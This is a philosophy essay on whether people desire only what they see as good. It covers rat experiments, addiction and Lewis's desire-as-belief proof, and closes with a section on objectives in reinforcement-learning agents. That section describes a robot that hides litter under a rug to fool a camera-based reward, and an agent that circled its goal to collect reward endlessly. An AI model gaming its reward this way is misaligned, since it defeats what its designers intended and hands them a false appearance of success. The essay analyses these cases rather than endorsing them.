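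The second group doesn't threaten the guise of the good. A nurse who still thinks her work is worthwhile but no longer wants to do it shows, at most, that someone can believe a thing is good without desiring it. Gregory can say that she still has the desire but isn't moved by it, like the depressed woman with the unanswered letter. This reply is less convincing if the nurse feels no regret and would turn down a cure. An appearance theorist can say that the work no longer looks good to her, and a non-cognitivist can say that she has lost the desire.

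The person in a foul mood does threaten the view that people want only what they see as good in some way. One can always say he sees some good in destruction, such as relief or a feeling of power, but he may sincerely deny it. In a related case, a woman smashes dishes out of anger, but not in order to express it. According to Orsi, Raz says that such actions have only "diminished intentionality". This may be true of a sudden outburst, but someone in a foul mood can spend an afternoon planning how to spoil a party.

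Yao proposes that we desire what human beings naturally find attractive, whether or not it looks good to us. This would explain why we can understand someone wanting to smash something precious but not someone wanting a saucer of mud. Human beings seem to be drawn to destruction when they are angry, but nobody is drawn to mud for its own sake. An appearance theorist might answer that finding something attractive is the same as its looking good to us. But on Yao's view, what counts as attractive depends on human nature, not on the agent's own standards.

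*Guises of Despair* (Han-Pile, 2025) describes a different kind of despair from Stocker's, in which someone desires a good that she believes she can't obtain, and the conflict leaves her unable to act. She hasn't stopped valuing anything, so her case is compatible with the guise of the good. It is more of a problem for Velleman and Gregory, who both hold that we can wish for but not desire what we believe to be impossible.

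### Rats drawn to salt and to shocks

Philosophers' examples depend on what people say about themselves. Experiments on rats avoid this, though they raise the question of whether a rat takes anything to be good or bad. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "liking", the pleasure an animal gets from a reward, from "wanting", the pull that the reward or a signal associated with it exerts on the animal. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea partly to Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that the pull depends on the animal's bodily state as well as on what it has learned.

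Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. Whenever they briefly slid a certain metal lever into the cage, the rats got an unpleasant taste as salty as the Dead Sea, and they came to find the lever repulsive. The researchers then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium for the first time in the animals' lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had only ever found such intense salt disgusting, so past pleasure can't explain the change. The result counts against versions of the reward theory on which wanting reflects only how rewarding something has been so far.

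This experiment doesn't show that the rats wanted something bad. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that sodium depletion increases "liking" for salt as well as "wanting". In another experiment, reported in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, rats normally licked less when they tasted a salty solution, but after sodium depletion they licked it vigorously, and their dopamine cells responded more strongly than they had to sugar. Sodium-depleted rats also need salt, so it was now good for them and would probably have tasted good. The surprising result is that they were drawn to its signal before finding this out.

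Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats attracted to something that hurt them. They used a virus to make cells in the central amygdala, a region that helps to give rewards and threats their importance, respond to laser light. Control rats received a virus that left the cells insensitive to light. The researchers first let rats choose between sugar and cocaine, and switched on the laser whenever a rat earned the option they had paired with it. By the fourth day, eleven rats with light-sensitive cells chose the laser-paired option 87 per cent of the time, whether that was sugar or cocaine. Five control rats chose it about half the time.

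Other rats then encountered a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. The six control rats soon learned to keep away, and most of them tried to bury the rod in bedding. The sixteen rats with light-sensitive cells kept coming back. In twenty-minute sessions, they received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed the rod on any given day, which no control rat ever did.

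The rats startled and pulled away from each shock just as the controls did, so the laser hadn't numbed them. It also didn't attract them to a wooden block or a harmless copy of the rod, so it wasn't simply making them chew things or rewarding them for being near an object. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five rats tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times each in fifteen minutes. Rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod, and did so more than three times as often as for a sound from their home cage. With the laser off, seven of eight rats cut their touches by more than half, and the rats began to bury the rod. In a later study, *Wanting what hurts*, stimulating only cells with the D1 type of dopamine receptor was enough to produce the attraction.

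The rats' startle suggests that the shock still hurt, but they may have got some pleasure from sniffing and chewing the rod. If they neither got nor expected any, this is "wanting" without "liking". On Michael Smith's account, the rats seem to want to reach the rod, since they find a way round an obstacle. On Smithies's account, they want to reach it only if the prospect gives them some pleasure or its absence gives them some displeasure.

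The rats don't seem to want the shock itself, because they recoil from it. But the shock must contribute something, because the harmless copy didn't attract them. Perhaps the stimulation magnifies and redirects the importance a thing already has. When the rats faced shocks they couldn't control, the same stimulation made them react more defensively to the signal that a shock was coming.

Whether the rats evaluate the rod depends on what evaluation requires. They presumably have no beliefs about reasons, so Gregory would call their state a drive or an approximation to desire. Raz sets aside animals without concepts. Hawkins's account doesn't require concepts, and an appearance theorist with a similar view could say that the rod looks good to the rats even as it hurts them. This is somewhat plausible, since they chew the rod as if it were food, and it is natural to say that the laser has fooled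 them. But their attraction could be a fault without misrepresenting anything, as an irregular heartbeat is. To show that the rats get the rod's value wrong, one would need to show that their attraction signals something about that value to the rest of the brain, and doesn't merely move them towards the rod.

### Craving in human addicts

Human addicts can say what they think of the drug, but many of them are poor counterexamples to the guise of the good. An addict in withdrawal wants relief, and relief is good. Schmid says that even a smoker who knows better smokes for a reason, which is to satisfy her craving. If this means ending an unpleasant feeling, she sees some good in smoking. If it means only getting what she wants, then to call smoking good is just to say that she wants to smoke, and the guise of the good becomes as trivial as it was for Hobbes.

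Cravings that return long after withdrawal, when someone sees a familiar bar or a needle, are stronger evidence against the guise of the good. Or suppose that a man who used to take heroin goes to great trouble to get injections so weak that he says he feels nothing from them. The drug would then be sustaining his habit without giving him any pleasure he notices. He might still see something good in the injections, though. He might hope to feel something next time, or think an injection better than an empty afternoon. To refute the guise of the good, one would need a person who wants the drug without enjoying it, expecting relief from it, or seeing any other point in taking it.

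### The three diagnoses

| Case | Desires are beliefs about reasons | Desires are appearances of value | Desires involve no judgement of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak-willed smoker | She believes she has more reason to abstain, but her weaker desire moves her | Smoking looks better to her than she believes it is | She wants most what she judges worse |
| Augustine's theft | He believes he has a reason to join in | Defiance or friendship looks good to him | He wants to steal, and need see no good in it |
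| Milton's Satan | He believes that badness is a reason | Liberty, or evil itself, looks good to him | He wants evil as evil |
| The torn-up ticket | She believes she has a reason to suffer | Suffering looks fitting to her | She wants what is bad for her |
| Raz's Luciferian | He has a confused belief about reasons, or deceives himself | Defiance looks splendid to him | He wants to defy reason |
| Stocker's foul mood | He believes he has some reason to destroy | Destruction looks good while the mood lasts | He wants to destroy |
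| Stocker's lost interest | The desire remains but has stopped moving her | Her work no longer looks good to her | She has lost the desire |
| Rats short of sodium | A drive, or something like a desire | Salt looks good, and now is | They want salt |
| Rats at the shock rod | A drive that the laser has misdirected | The rod looks good although it hurts | They want to reach the rod |
| Craving without pleasure | A drive, or an unacknowledged belief about a reason | The drug still looks good | The addict wants the drug |

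### What would settle the matter

Each of the three accounts offers some explanation of every case, which should make us suspicious. If a defender of the guise of the good can always find a good that the agent must have seen, no example could count against the thesis.

Raz holds that anyone who acts intentionally sees some good in the action, but he admits that this thesis is "to some extent self-verifying". When Johnny says he is a fish and slaps the bathwater, the only sign that he sees any good in this may be that he does it intentionally. Raz would then credit him with the belief because the thesis requires it. He doesn't think this refutes the thesis, because we attribute other beliefs in the same way. If Johnny believes that his brother is a bachelor, we conclude without further evidence that he believes his brother is unmarried.

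Raz accepts that the comparison works only if we already have good grounds for the thesis. His grounds are that people guide an intentional action by what they believe about it, which suggests that they approve of it, and that people approve of what they think has value. But the father in Setiya's example guides his flight by what he believes about the fire and doesn't seem to approve of fleeing at all. The cases Raz wants to explain with the thesis therefore also cast doubt on his argument for it.

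Some defenders say the thesis is purely formal, meaning that it describes the structure of action and doesn't limit what people can want, so Stocker's examples don't count against it. Yao replies that these defenders can't also use the thesis to separate desires from urges that make no sense. The man who wants a saucer of mud seems not to have a real desire because nothing about the mud could appeal to him. If he can see anything as good, the thesis no longer excludes his case.

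Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, agrees that arguing over examples is "bound to lead to stalemate", and tries to derive the thesis from a general theory of goodness. He suggests that what is good for a living thing is whatever fulfils the tendencies of its nature. If so, we should expect human beings to pursue good things. But a plant that grows towards the light fulfils its nature without seeing anything as good, so the theory needs a further step to explain how people see what they want.

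One could also weaken the thesis to allow exceptions. Perhaps people want what they see as good in the sense that birds lay eggs, although many individual birds never do. Orsi doubts that this helps, because we can explain a bird that doesn't lay by its genes or surroundings, and it isn't clear what would similarly explain a perverse agent. We also couldn't determine from the weaker thesis whether the smoker who sees nothing good in smoking is an exception.

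Opponents face a similar charge. A Humean who says that a desire lies behind every action can always posit one to explain whatever a person does. So each side needs evidence for what it posits besides the behaviour it is trying to explain.

The obvious test of the view that desires are beliefs is whether desires respond to evidence. If we convinced an addict that the drug would bring him no pleasure, relief or anything else he cares about, his desire should fade about as readily as his other beliefs about reasons do. If it stayed just as strong, Gregory would have to call it a drive, which again raises the problem of how to recognise a drive.

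An appearance theorist should expect a craving to affect more than what the addict does. While the craving lasts, the addict should find it easier to think of points in the drug's favour. The drug should also look better to him even when he has no chance of getting it, just as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to someone with no practical reason to compare them. If the craving had neither effect but still led him to make plans and spend his savings, the claim that the drug looked good to him would explain little.

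## Lewis's proof that desire is not belief in goodness, and the replies

Arguments over cases have not settled whether desires are beliefs about value. In *Desire as Belief* (1988) and a 1996 sequel, David Lewis instead used the mathematics of rational choice to argue that how much a rational person wants something cannot always equal how strongly she believes it to be good.

Lewis begins with a philosophy department that must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, to hire him. An *anti-Humean*, who thinks that beliefs about value can move us without a separate desire, will say that your belief moved you to act against your desire. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate.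 An anti-Humean can accept this and add that the cold desire was your belief about what would be good, or at least that you couldn't have had the belief without it. Lewis aims his proof at this last claim.

### Credence and desirability

Lewis uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which describes a rational person by two sets of numbers. Her *credence* in a proposition A, written P(A), is how strongly she believes it, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. P(B | A) is her credence in B supposing A is true, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). If she learns A and nothing else, her new credence in B should be her old P(B | A), a rule called *conditionalization*.

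The *desirability* of A, written V(A), measures how much she wants A to be true. It is an average of the values of the different ways in which A might come true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. If S is any other proposition:

V(A) = V(A and S) × P(S | A) + V(A and not-S) × P(not-S | A)

Suppose a dry picnic is worth 1 to her and a wet one 0.2, and she thinks a picnic tomorrow would have a 0.75 chance of staying dry. The desirability of the picnic is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. On the usual interpretation, which Leonard Savage suggested to Jeffrey, V measures how much she would welcome the news that A is true.

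For every proposition A, Lewis supposes, there is a proposition A° (pronounced "A halo") that says that A is good. He leaves open what goodness consists in. The thesis he attacks is that for any rational person, whatever she comes to believe,

V(A) = P(A°)

If you are 90 per cent sure that Meane getting the job would be good, your desire for Meane to get it has a strength of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

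### The contradiction

Suppose that a person for whom this equation holds learns that A is true. V(A) depends on how likely the various ways for A to be true are *given A*, and learning A does not change those likelihoods. As long as she values each fully described outcome as before, V(A) stays the same. This is the principle of *Invariance*. But the equation should still hold after she has learned A, when her credence in A° is her old P(A° | A). So:

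P(A° | A) = V(A) = P(A°)

Her credence that A is good must therefore be independent of whether A is true. This is already hard to believe. Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, gives the example of John, who will come to the party only if he is in a good mood, in which case the party will be a success. John's arrival is therefore evidence that his coming is good. If credences about goodness had to be independent, nothing could be evidence of its own goodness.

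Lewis then shows that this independence cannot last. Let A be "Meane gets the job" and A° be "it would be good if Meane got the job". Suppose your credence in each is 1/2 and they are independent, so the four combinations are equally likely. A colleague who knows how the vote went and is an excellent judge of philosophers tells you that at least one of the propositions is true. Your credence in that was 3/4. You now rule out the combination in which both are false and divide your credence equally among the other three.

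| | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(A° given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| V(A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Your credence that it would be good for Meane to get the job has risen to 2/3. But you want Meane to get it exactly as much as before, because if Meane gets it, what your colleague told you is automatically true and gives you no information about how good the result is. The equation requires these two numbers to be equal, and they aren't. Either the equation is false or learning by conditionalization is irrational, and Lewis thinks it is clearly the equation that is false.

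The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, use different news, that A and A° are *not both* true. In the example, this would reduce P(A° | A) to 0 but leave P(A°) at 1/3. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, say that it doesn't help to claim only that desire and belief are roughly equal or proportional, because the gaps can be so large and can go in either direction. The equation holds only in trivial cases, such as when the person is already certain about everything relevant. Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) sum up a related result in their title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

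### Whether anyone should accept the equation

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, counts Ruth Weintraub and Steven Daskal among the critics who think the equation states anti-Humeanism poorly and that better statements escape the proof. The equation is certainly crude, because it measures how much you want something by how sure you are that it is good and leaves out how good you think it is.

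*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, gives an example in which the equation has implausible results. Your friends Ann and Bob have fallen out of a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good for Ann to be saved, so the equation puts the desirability of her rescue close to 1. If the desirability of both drowning is 0, saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving only Ann. But the desirability of saving both can't be close to 2, because no credence is greater than 1. For it to be twice as desirable, you would have to be no more than about 50 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann. With six friends in the water, you would have to be no more than about one-sixth sure that it would be good to save any one of them.

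So the equation is false whether or not Lewis's proof works. Gregory isn't committed to it either, since he measures a desire by how weighty the person believes a reason to be, not by how confident they are. But allowing for degrees of goodness is not enough to answer Lewis. The natural revision is to multiply each degree to which A might be good by one's credence that A is good to that degree, and add up the results. Lewis argued that this version fails in the same way. The Meane example is the special case in which the only degrees are 0 and 1.

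Piller also thinks that the proof would refute far too much if it worked. Because Lewis leaves the interpretation of "good" open, the proof would apply to someone who cares only about her own good and wants whatever she concludes is best for herself, as well as to a moralist. It would apply even if "good" meant "likely to satisfy my desires". Humeans therefore have their own reason to look for a mistake in it. Michael Smith, for instance, allows that rationality might require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, but he denies that the beliefs and desires are the same states.

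### Desire as expected goodness

The simplest reply replaces belief with expectation. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person wants a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. We rank complete possible outcomes by how good they are, and let G₁, G₂ and so on say that the outcome is good to degree 1, degree 2 and so on. Then:

V(A) = 1 × P(G₁ | A) + 2 × P(G₂ | A) + …

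If outcomes are either good or not, this reduces to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that things turn out well. This equation still holds after your colleague's news about Meane, because the news changes neither side. Stefánsson and Bradley show that Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula once outcomes are ranked in this way. It also gives sensible results for Ann and Bob, since a very good outcome is more likely if both are saved.

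On Broome's view, a desire depends on your beliefs about what is good, but its strength isn't your credence in any one proposition, such as the proposition that A is good. Suppose there were some proposition C in which your credence always equalled P(G | A). If you learned that A or C is true, and weren't already certain of it, your credence in C would rise but P(G | A) would stay the same, as in the Meane example. So there is no such C. Lewis had proved a similar result in 1976 about sentences of the form "if A, then B".

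Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents can both accept this and disagree only about whether people's desires determine which outcomes are good. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks an anti-Humean will naturally want more, because Broome's equation gives a role to judgements about complete outcomes, but we also seem to be moved by more ordinary judgements, such as that it would be good to give this money to charity. Broome could reply that such a judgement is usually an estimate of how things will go if we give the money, which is what his equation measures.

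Lewis himself discussed the equation V(A) = P(G | A) in answer to Huw Price. Price had proposed that we should assess a possible outcome on the supposition that it is actual, which gives V(A) = P(A° | A). Piller objects that, on this proposal, people who believe that whatever happens is good would have to want both a thing and its opposite to the highest degree. Lewis objected that the proposal amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), which he called "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". As Campbell reconstructs his reasoning, if G is the same for everyone, rational people with the same credences must all want the same things. Lewis wanted to refute anti-Humeans who allow such people's desires to differ. But someone who thinks that goodness is objective may gladly accept that they must want the same things.

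Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, argues that Broome's equation is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Since the equation follows from Jeffrey's formula and a ranking of outcomes, a defender who accepts the result has to reject one of the other conditions.

### Campbell's charge that the argument is unsound

Campbell thinks that Lewis's proof assumes the falsity of what it attacks. Let H say that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good for a good state of affairs to obtain, so a rational person's credence in H° is 1. Her credence that it would be good for a good state of affairs *not* to obtain is 0. If Lewis's equation is right, then V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. Putting these values into Jeffrey's formula gives V(A) = P(H | A). Since the equation also says that V(A) =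 P(A°), it follows that:

P(A°) = P(H | A)

So if the equation is true, your credence that A is good is already conditional on A. Supposing A again makes no difference, so P(A° | A) and P(A°) are always equal. Campbell concludes that Lewis should not have treated A and A° as two ordinary propositions that can be true or false in any combination.

But we have just seen that no proposition can play this role. If A° is a proposition, someone can tell you that A or A° is true, and your credence in A° will rise while P(H | A) stays the same. Campbell's derivation therefore looks more like another refutation of the equation than a defence of it. Campbell anticipates this reply and points out that it differs from Lewis's own argument, and that it draws on Lewis's earlier results about conditionals, which philosophers dispute. The first point is fair to Lewis's text but doesn't help defend the equation.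 The second would help only if we could reject those results and still treat A° as something a person can believe to a degree and learn about, as the equation does.

### Causal decision theory

Jeffrey's V measures how welcome a piece of news would be, but an act that would be good news is not always worth doing. In Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration, you may take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand pounds. A very reliable predictor has already put a million pounds in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that one. Taking only the closed box would be good news, because it would indicate that the million is there. Causal decision theorists say you should take both boxes, because your choice can't affect what is inside. They weight each outcome by how likely it *would be* if you did the act, not by how likely it is given that you do it.

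Lewis accepted causal decision theory as an account of what to choose but thought that V was the right measure of desire. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997) argues that an anti-Humean can escape his proof by using the causal measure instead. If V measures desire, then in Newcomb's problem you want, all things considered, to take one box and could easily do so, yet it is rational for you to take both, which is odd. Invariance fails on the causal measure. Before you choose, taking both boxes may seem very attractive because the million may well be in the closed box. Once you learn that you have taken both, you are almost certain that the closed box is empty, so having taken both is worth much less to you.

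Williams answers that this only postpones the contradiction. For someone who is certain how everything depends causally on everything else, the probability an outcome would have if A were true equals its probability given A, so the two measures agree and Lewis's proof applies to her. If the equation is meant to hold for every rational person, it has to hold for her too.

One version of causal decision theory does escape. It interprets A° as "if A were true, things would go well", and uses one's credence in conditionals of this sort to measure how likely something would be if A were true. Williams thinks that its recommendations are terrible. Suppose you are offered a game in which someone tosses a fair coin a vast number of times. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two sweets. If you don't play, you get one sweet. On some theories of conditionals, you can be certain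 that the coin *wouldn't* land heads every time, although there is a tiny chance that it would. The decision theory then gives hell no weight, so it recommends playing for the extra sweet. One could blame those theories of conditionals, but Williams expects similar cases whenever credences in conditionals differ from the known chances.

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe. Either reply would limit what we can conclude about people from the proof, without showing a mistake in it.

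### What one can learn, and what "good" means

Williams doubts the proof for a different reason. It requires that a rational person could learn "A or A°" and nothing else, but perhaps not every proposition can be learned in this way. Bradley and List make a similar idea precise. They divide each possible world into factual and evaluative parts, and consider people for whom the two are independent. If such a person learns only facts, her credences about value stay the same, and the equation and Invariance can both hold. Your colleague's news mixed fact and value, so this model excludes it.

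Rational people can presumably receive mixed news, since your colleague might well say such a thing. John's party is also a problem, because his arrival is a fact that seems to bear on whether his coming is good. Bradley and List reply that the equation is least objectionable when A is a *complete* description of the facts. If the description already includes John's mood and how the party goes, his arrival can't be evidence of anything further about them, and only value remains uncertain. This is plausible, but the desirability of less detailed propositions is then an average over the complete ones, so the result is close to Broome's view.

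When facts and values *are* correlated, Bradley and List think we should give up Invariance. They imagine an athlete who is poor at sprinting and good at the high jump. She would prefer that athletic greatness depended more on jumping than on sprinting, but might prefer the opposite if she learned that she would sprint well. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

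Lewis had defended Invariance by pointing out that a complete possibility includes a hypothesis about what is good. Suppose that pain is the only good and that we are all about to suffer excruciating pain for ever. Lewis says that this would be good, although he is nearly certain that pain isn't good. His beliefs affect how *likely* he thinks the possibility is, but not how he values it. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this requires propositions that describe their own goodness, such as "A is true, B is false, and it would be good if this whole proposition were true". An anti-Humean can say that rain tomorrow would be good without believing in such strange propositions.

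They also think that Invariance conflicts with the theory Lewis was using. Jeffrey gave every proposition that is certain the same neutral desirability, because learning it is no news. Suppose that surviving the day is 2 points better than dying, and that neutral is 0. If you have a 50 per cent chance of surviving, the news that you will survive has a desirability of +1 and the news that you won't has −1. If your chance is 99 per cent, the figures are +0.02 and −1.98. Once you are certain you will survive, the desirability of that news is 0. So learning A usually changes V(A).

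This is right about news, but giving up Invariance alone doesn't save the equation. If the equation still holds after you learn A, your credence that A is good must equal the neutral value, *whatever A is*. After learning that Ann was rescued, you would have to be exactly as confident that her rescue was good as you would have been that her drowning was good, had you learned that she drowned. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this by letting the content of "A is good to degree *i*" change as you learn things. The claim is then roughly about how much better A is than what you already expected.

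Hájek and Pettit had already proposed that the proposition expressed by "it would be good if A" should depend on the person's state. The thesis Lewis argues against says that for each A, a single proposition A° satisfies the equation in every state the person might be in. Hájek and Pettit require only that for each A and each state, some proposition satisfies it. When your colleague gives you the news about Meane, your credence in the old A° rises to 2/3, but "it would be good if Meane got the job" may now express a different proposition, in which your credence is 1/2.

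Lewis objected that this is too easy, since one can nearly always find *some* proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several familiar theories of ethics predict such shifts. If "that is good" means "I approve of that", its content depends on the speaker's attitudes. If the right act is the one with the best results by the agent's own estimate, what "right" picks out depends on her credences. Piller adds that even an objectivist should say that a lottery ticket becomes more valuable when it wins.

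The approval theory has the well-known drawback that if I say something is good and you say it isn't, we have each described our own attitudes and haven't contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit reply that if we assume our minds work alike, a difference in approval shows that at least one of us has made a mistake. But the approval theory would also make it hard for a desire to be inaccurate, since wanting a thing and approving of it usually go together. Their account of "right" is more promising, because the agent can still be mistaken about which results are good.

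### The remaining dispute and the reach of the proof

The dispute now depends mainly on the premise that "A is good" expresses the same proposition whatever else a person believes, and that she can believe and learn about this proposition like any other. Invariance has received more attention, but rejecting it helps only if we also reject this premise. Anyone who keeps the premise, as believers in objective goodness will probably want to, should give up Lewis's equation and agree with Broome that rational desire follows expected goodness.

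Whichever side is right, the proof is about *how strongly* an ideally rational person wants things; weakness of will already shows that ordinary people's desires don't match their beliefs about value. The proof does not show that anyone wants what she believes to be bad. After you hear your colleague's news, your desire that Meane get the job has strength 1/2, and you are 2/3 sure that this would be good. Your desire is weaker than the equation requires, but you still want something you think is probably good.

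The proof also doesn't show that a smoker who thinks smoking would be bad in every respect can rationally want a cigarette. Lewis's equation implies that she is irrational, so refuting it removes one reason to think so. But if she is certain that every outcome in which she smokes would be worthless, the expected goodness of smoking is zero, and on Broome's view a rational person in her position wouldn't want the cigarette at all.

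## What counts as an objective in an artificial agent

Many artificial agents calculate something much like Broome's expected goodness, but they average reward instead of goodness. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers let a system act, give its results a score (the reward), and adjust the system so that it scores higher in future. People use the word "objective" for at least four things, and whether such a system has anything like a desire depends on which of them we mean.

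Suppose a company trains a robot to tidy its office. After each round, the robot gets 1 point if a ceiling camera detects no litter on the floor. The robot pushes the litter under a rug and gets the point, although its designers wanted the litter in the bin.

### Four senses of "objective"

The *reward function*, here the camera's rule, scores outcomes during training. It is misaligned if it ranks outcomes differently than the designers would. The camera's rule is misaligned because hidden litter earns as much as binned litter. "Misaligned" means in conflict with what the designers or users want, which isn't always the same as bad. A robot that picks locks for a burglar may do exactly what its user wants. Engineers also run into trouble when they reward progress towards a goal to speed up learning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learned to circle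 its goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without finishing the task.

The *value estimate* is the system's learned prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or action. A chess position may earn no reward itself but have a high value because it usually leads to a win. The estimate is misaligned if it favours outcomes that the designers would rank lower. This can happen even with a good reward function. If every office in training had red bins, the robot may have learned to value putting litter into anything red, including a postbox. Conversely, a bad reward function may do no harm if the robot never tries the rug.

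A third sense is the *goal we infer from behaviour*. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung 2025) adopts a deliberately undemanding account of such goals from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Such a system usually reaches a particular state from many starting points and restores that state after a disturbance. A bacterium that swims away from poison has goals in this sense, and so does a chess program whose moves we predict by assuming it is trying to capture our queen. A pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep bringing about any particular state.

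An inferred goal is misaligned if it conflicts with what the designers wanted, but behaviour often fits several goals equally well. Until the robot reached the rug, "clear the floor" and "make the floor look clear to the camera" predicted the same movements. Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof by Abbeel and Ng that one can learn to imitate an expert's behaviour even when one cannot identify the exact reward function behind it. Multiplying every reward by ten, for instance, leaves the best course of action unchanged.

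We may also attribute a grander goal than the system has. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* gives the example of a thermostat whose only instruction is to start the air conditioning when the thermometer passes a certain reading. It does this perfectly, even when sunlight on the thermometer makes a cool room seem hot. If we think its goal is to keep the room comfortable, it looks stupid when it fails to close the blinds on a hot day.

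Finally, the objective may be a *goal stated in the prompt*, the text a user gives to a language model. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that humans still supply most of the goals of AI agents, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, while the system works out the intermediate steps. A stated goal is misaligned if it isn't what the user really wants. Someone who types "delete the files I never open" may still want to keep the file containing her will. If the instruction matches what the user wants but the system does something else, the misalignment lies elsewhere, perhaps in what the system learned during training. Some agents choose their own goals. In *Subjective functions* (2025), the agent selects a state to aim for, and this choice determines what counts as reward.

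### A worked example

Suppose the robot keeps an estimate of the reward for pushing litter under the rug. The estimate starts at 0, and after each attempt it moves half-way towards the reward received:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

The camera gives a reward of 1 every time. If the designers had scored the outcome themselves, they would have given it −1.

| Attempts | Estimate | Distance from the reward (1) | Distance from the designers' score (−1) |
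|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.875 |

After ten attempts the estimate is about 0.999. It now predicts the reward very accurately, but it has moved steadily away from the score the designers would have given. The learning has worked properly. If the designers had replaced the camera's score with their own after the second attempt, the next update would have changed the estimate from 0.75 to −0.125, and the robot would have had reason to try something else.

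Rewards often come only after several actions. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes a method that handles this. The system takes the estimated value of the best action now available, discounts it slightly because it lies in the future, and adds the reward just received. It then moves its estimate for the previous action towards this total. Suppose the robot must first lift the corner of the rug, which earns nothing. If pushing the litter underneath has an estimate of 0.75 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The estimate for lifting the corner moves half-way from 0 to 0.675, to about 0.34. The robot now favours lifting the corner, which brings no reward itself, because it leads to an action that does.

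Butlin thinks this sensitivity to means and ends makes such a system an agent. He contrasts such systems with AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct ones. AlexNet also improved through feedback, but its answer to one photograph had no effect on which photograph came next, so it couldn't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. On Butlin's view, having a goal requires a history of the right kind of learning or selection, which is a stricter condition than Dung's. A chess program whose programmers wrote every rule by hand may have goals on Dung's account, since attributing them helps us predict its moves, but it hasn't learned which moves serve which ends.

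### Between belief and desire

The value estimate resembles a belief because evidence corrects it. If the reward is lower than predicted, the estimate falls. It also resembles a desire, because the robot takes whichever action has the highest estimate. Gregory argued that one state can have both directions of fit, and the value estimate looks like a very simple example.

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* gives a reason to resist this conclusion. Observation can confirm a belief that it is raining but not a wish for rain, so the paper infers that new desires must come from old ones or from some outside influence, such as a programmer. This suggests that the robot wanted reward all along and that the estimate is only its belief about how to get it.

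The robot may have nothing that corresponds to a desire for reward. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that in a simple network the reward arrives after the network has processed its input and chosen an action. The reward changes how the network will respond next time, but the network doesn't represent it as something to pursue.

A forum post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares one kind of learning system to an agent with desires and a little demon that manipulates them. If the robot is like this, the point it gets from the camera doesn't show that its estimate was mistaken, but only makes it go for the rug more. The arithmetic is the same whether the point corrects an estimate or strengthens a desire. But an estimate of 0.75 predicts a definite amount of reward, which we can compare with the amount that arrives,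 so it seems to be the sort of thing that can be wrong. That makes it like a belief, at least about reward.

### Goodness or future reward

The estimate is better described as representing future reward than as representing hiding the litter as good, because reward is the only thing that corrects it. Lifting the rug to reveal the mess would make no lasting difference to the estimate unless it also changed the camera's score. On the first description the estimate is nearly right, whereas on the second it is badly wrong and further training makes it worse. The designers can call the estimate wrong about what they wanted, but it wasn't trained to meet that standard.

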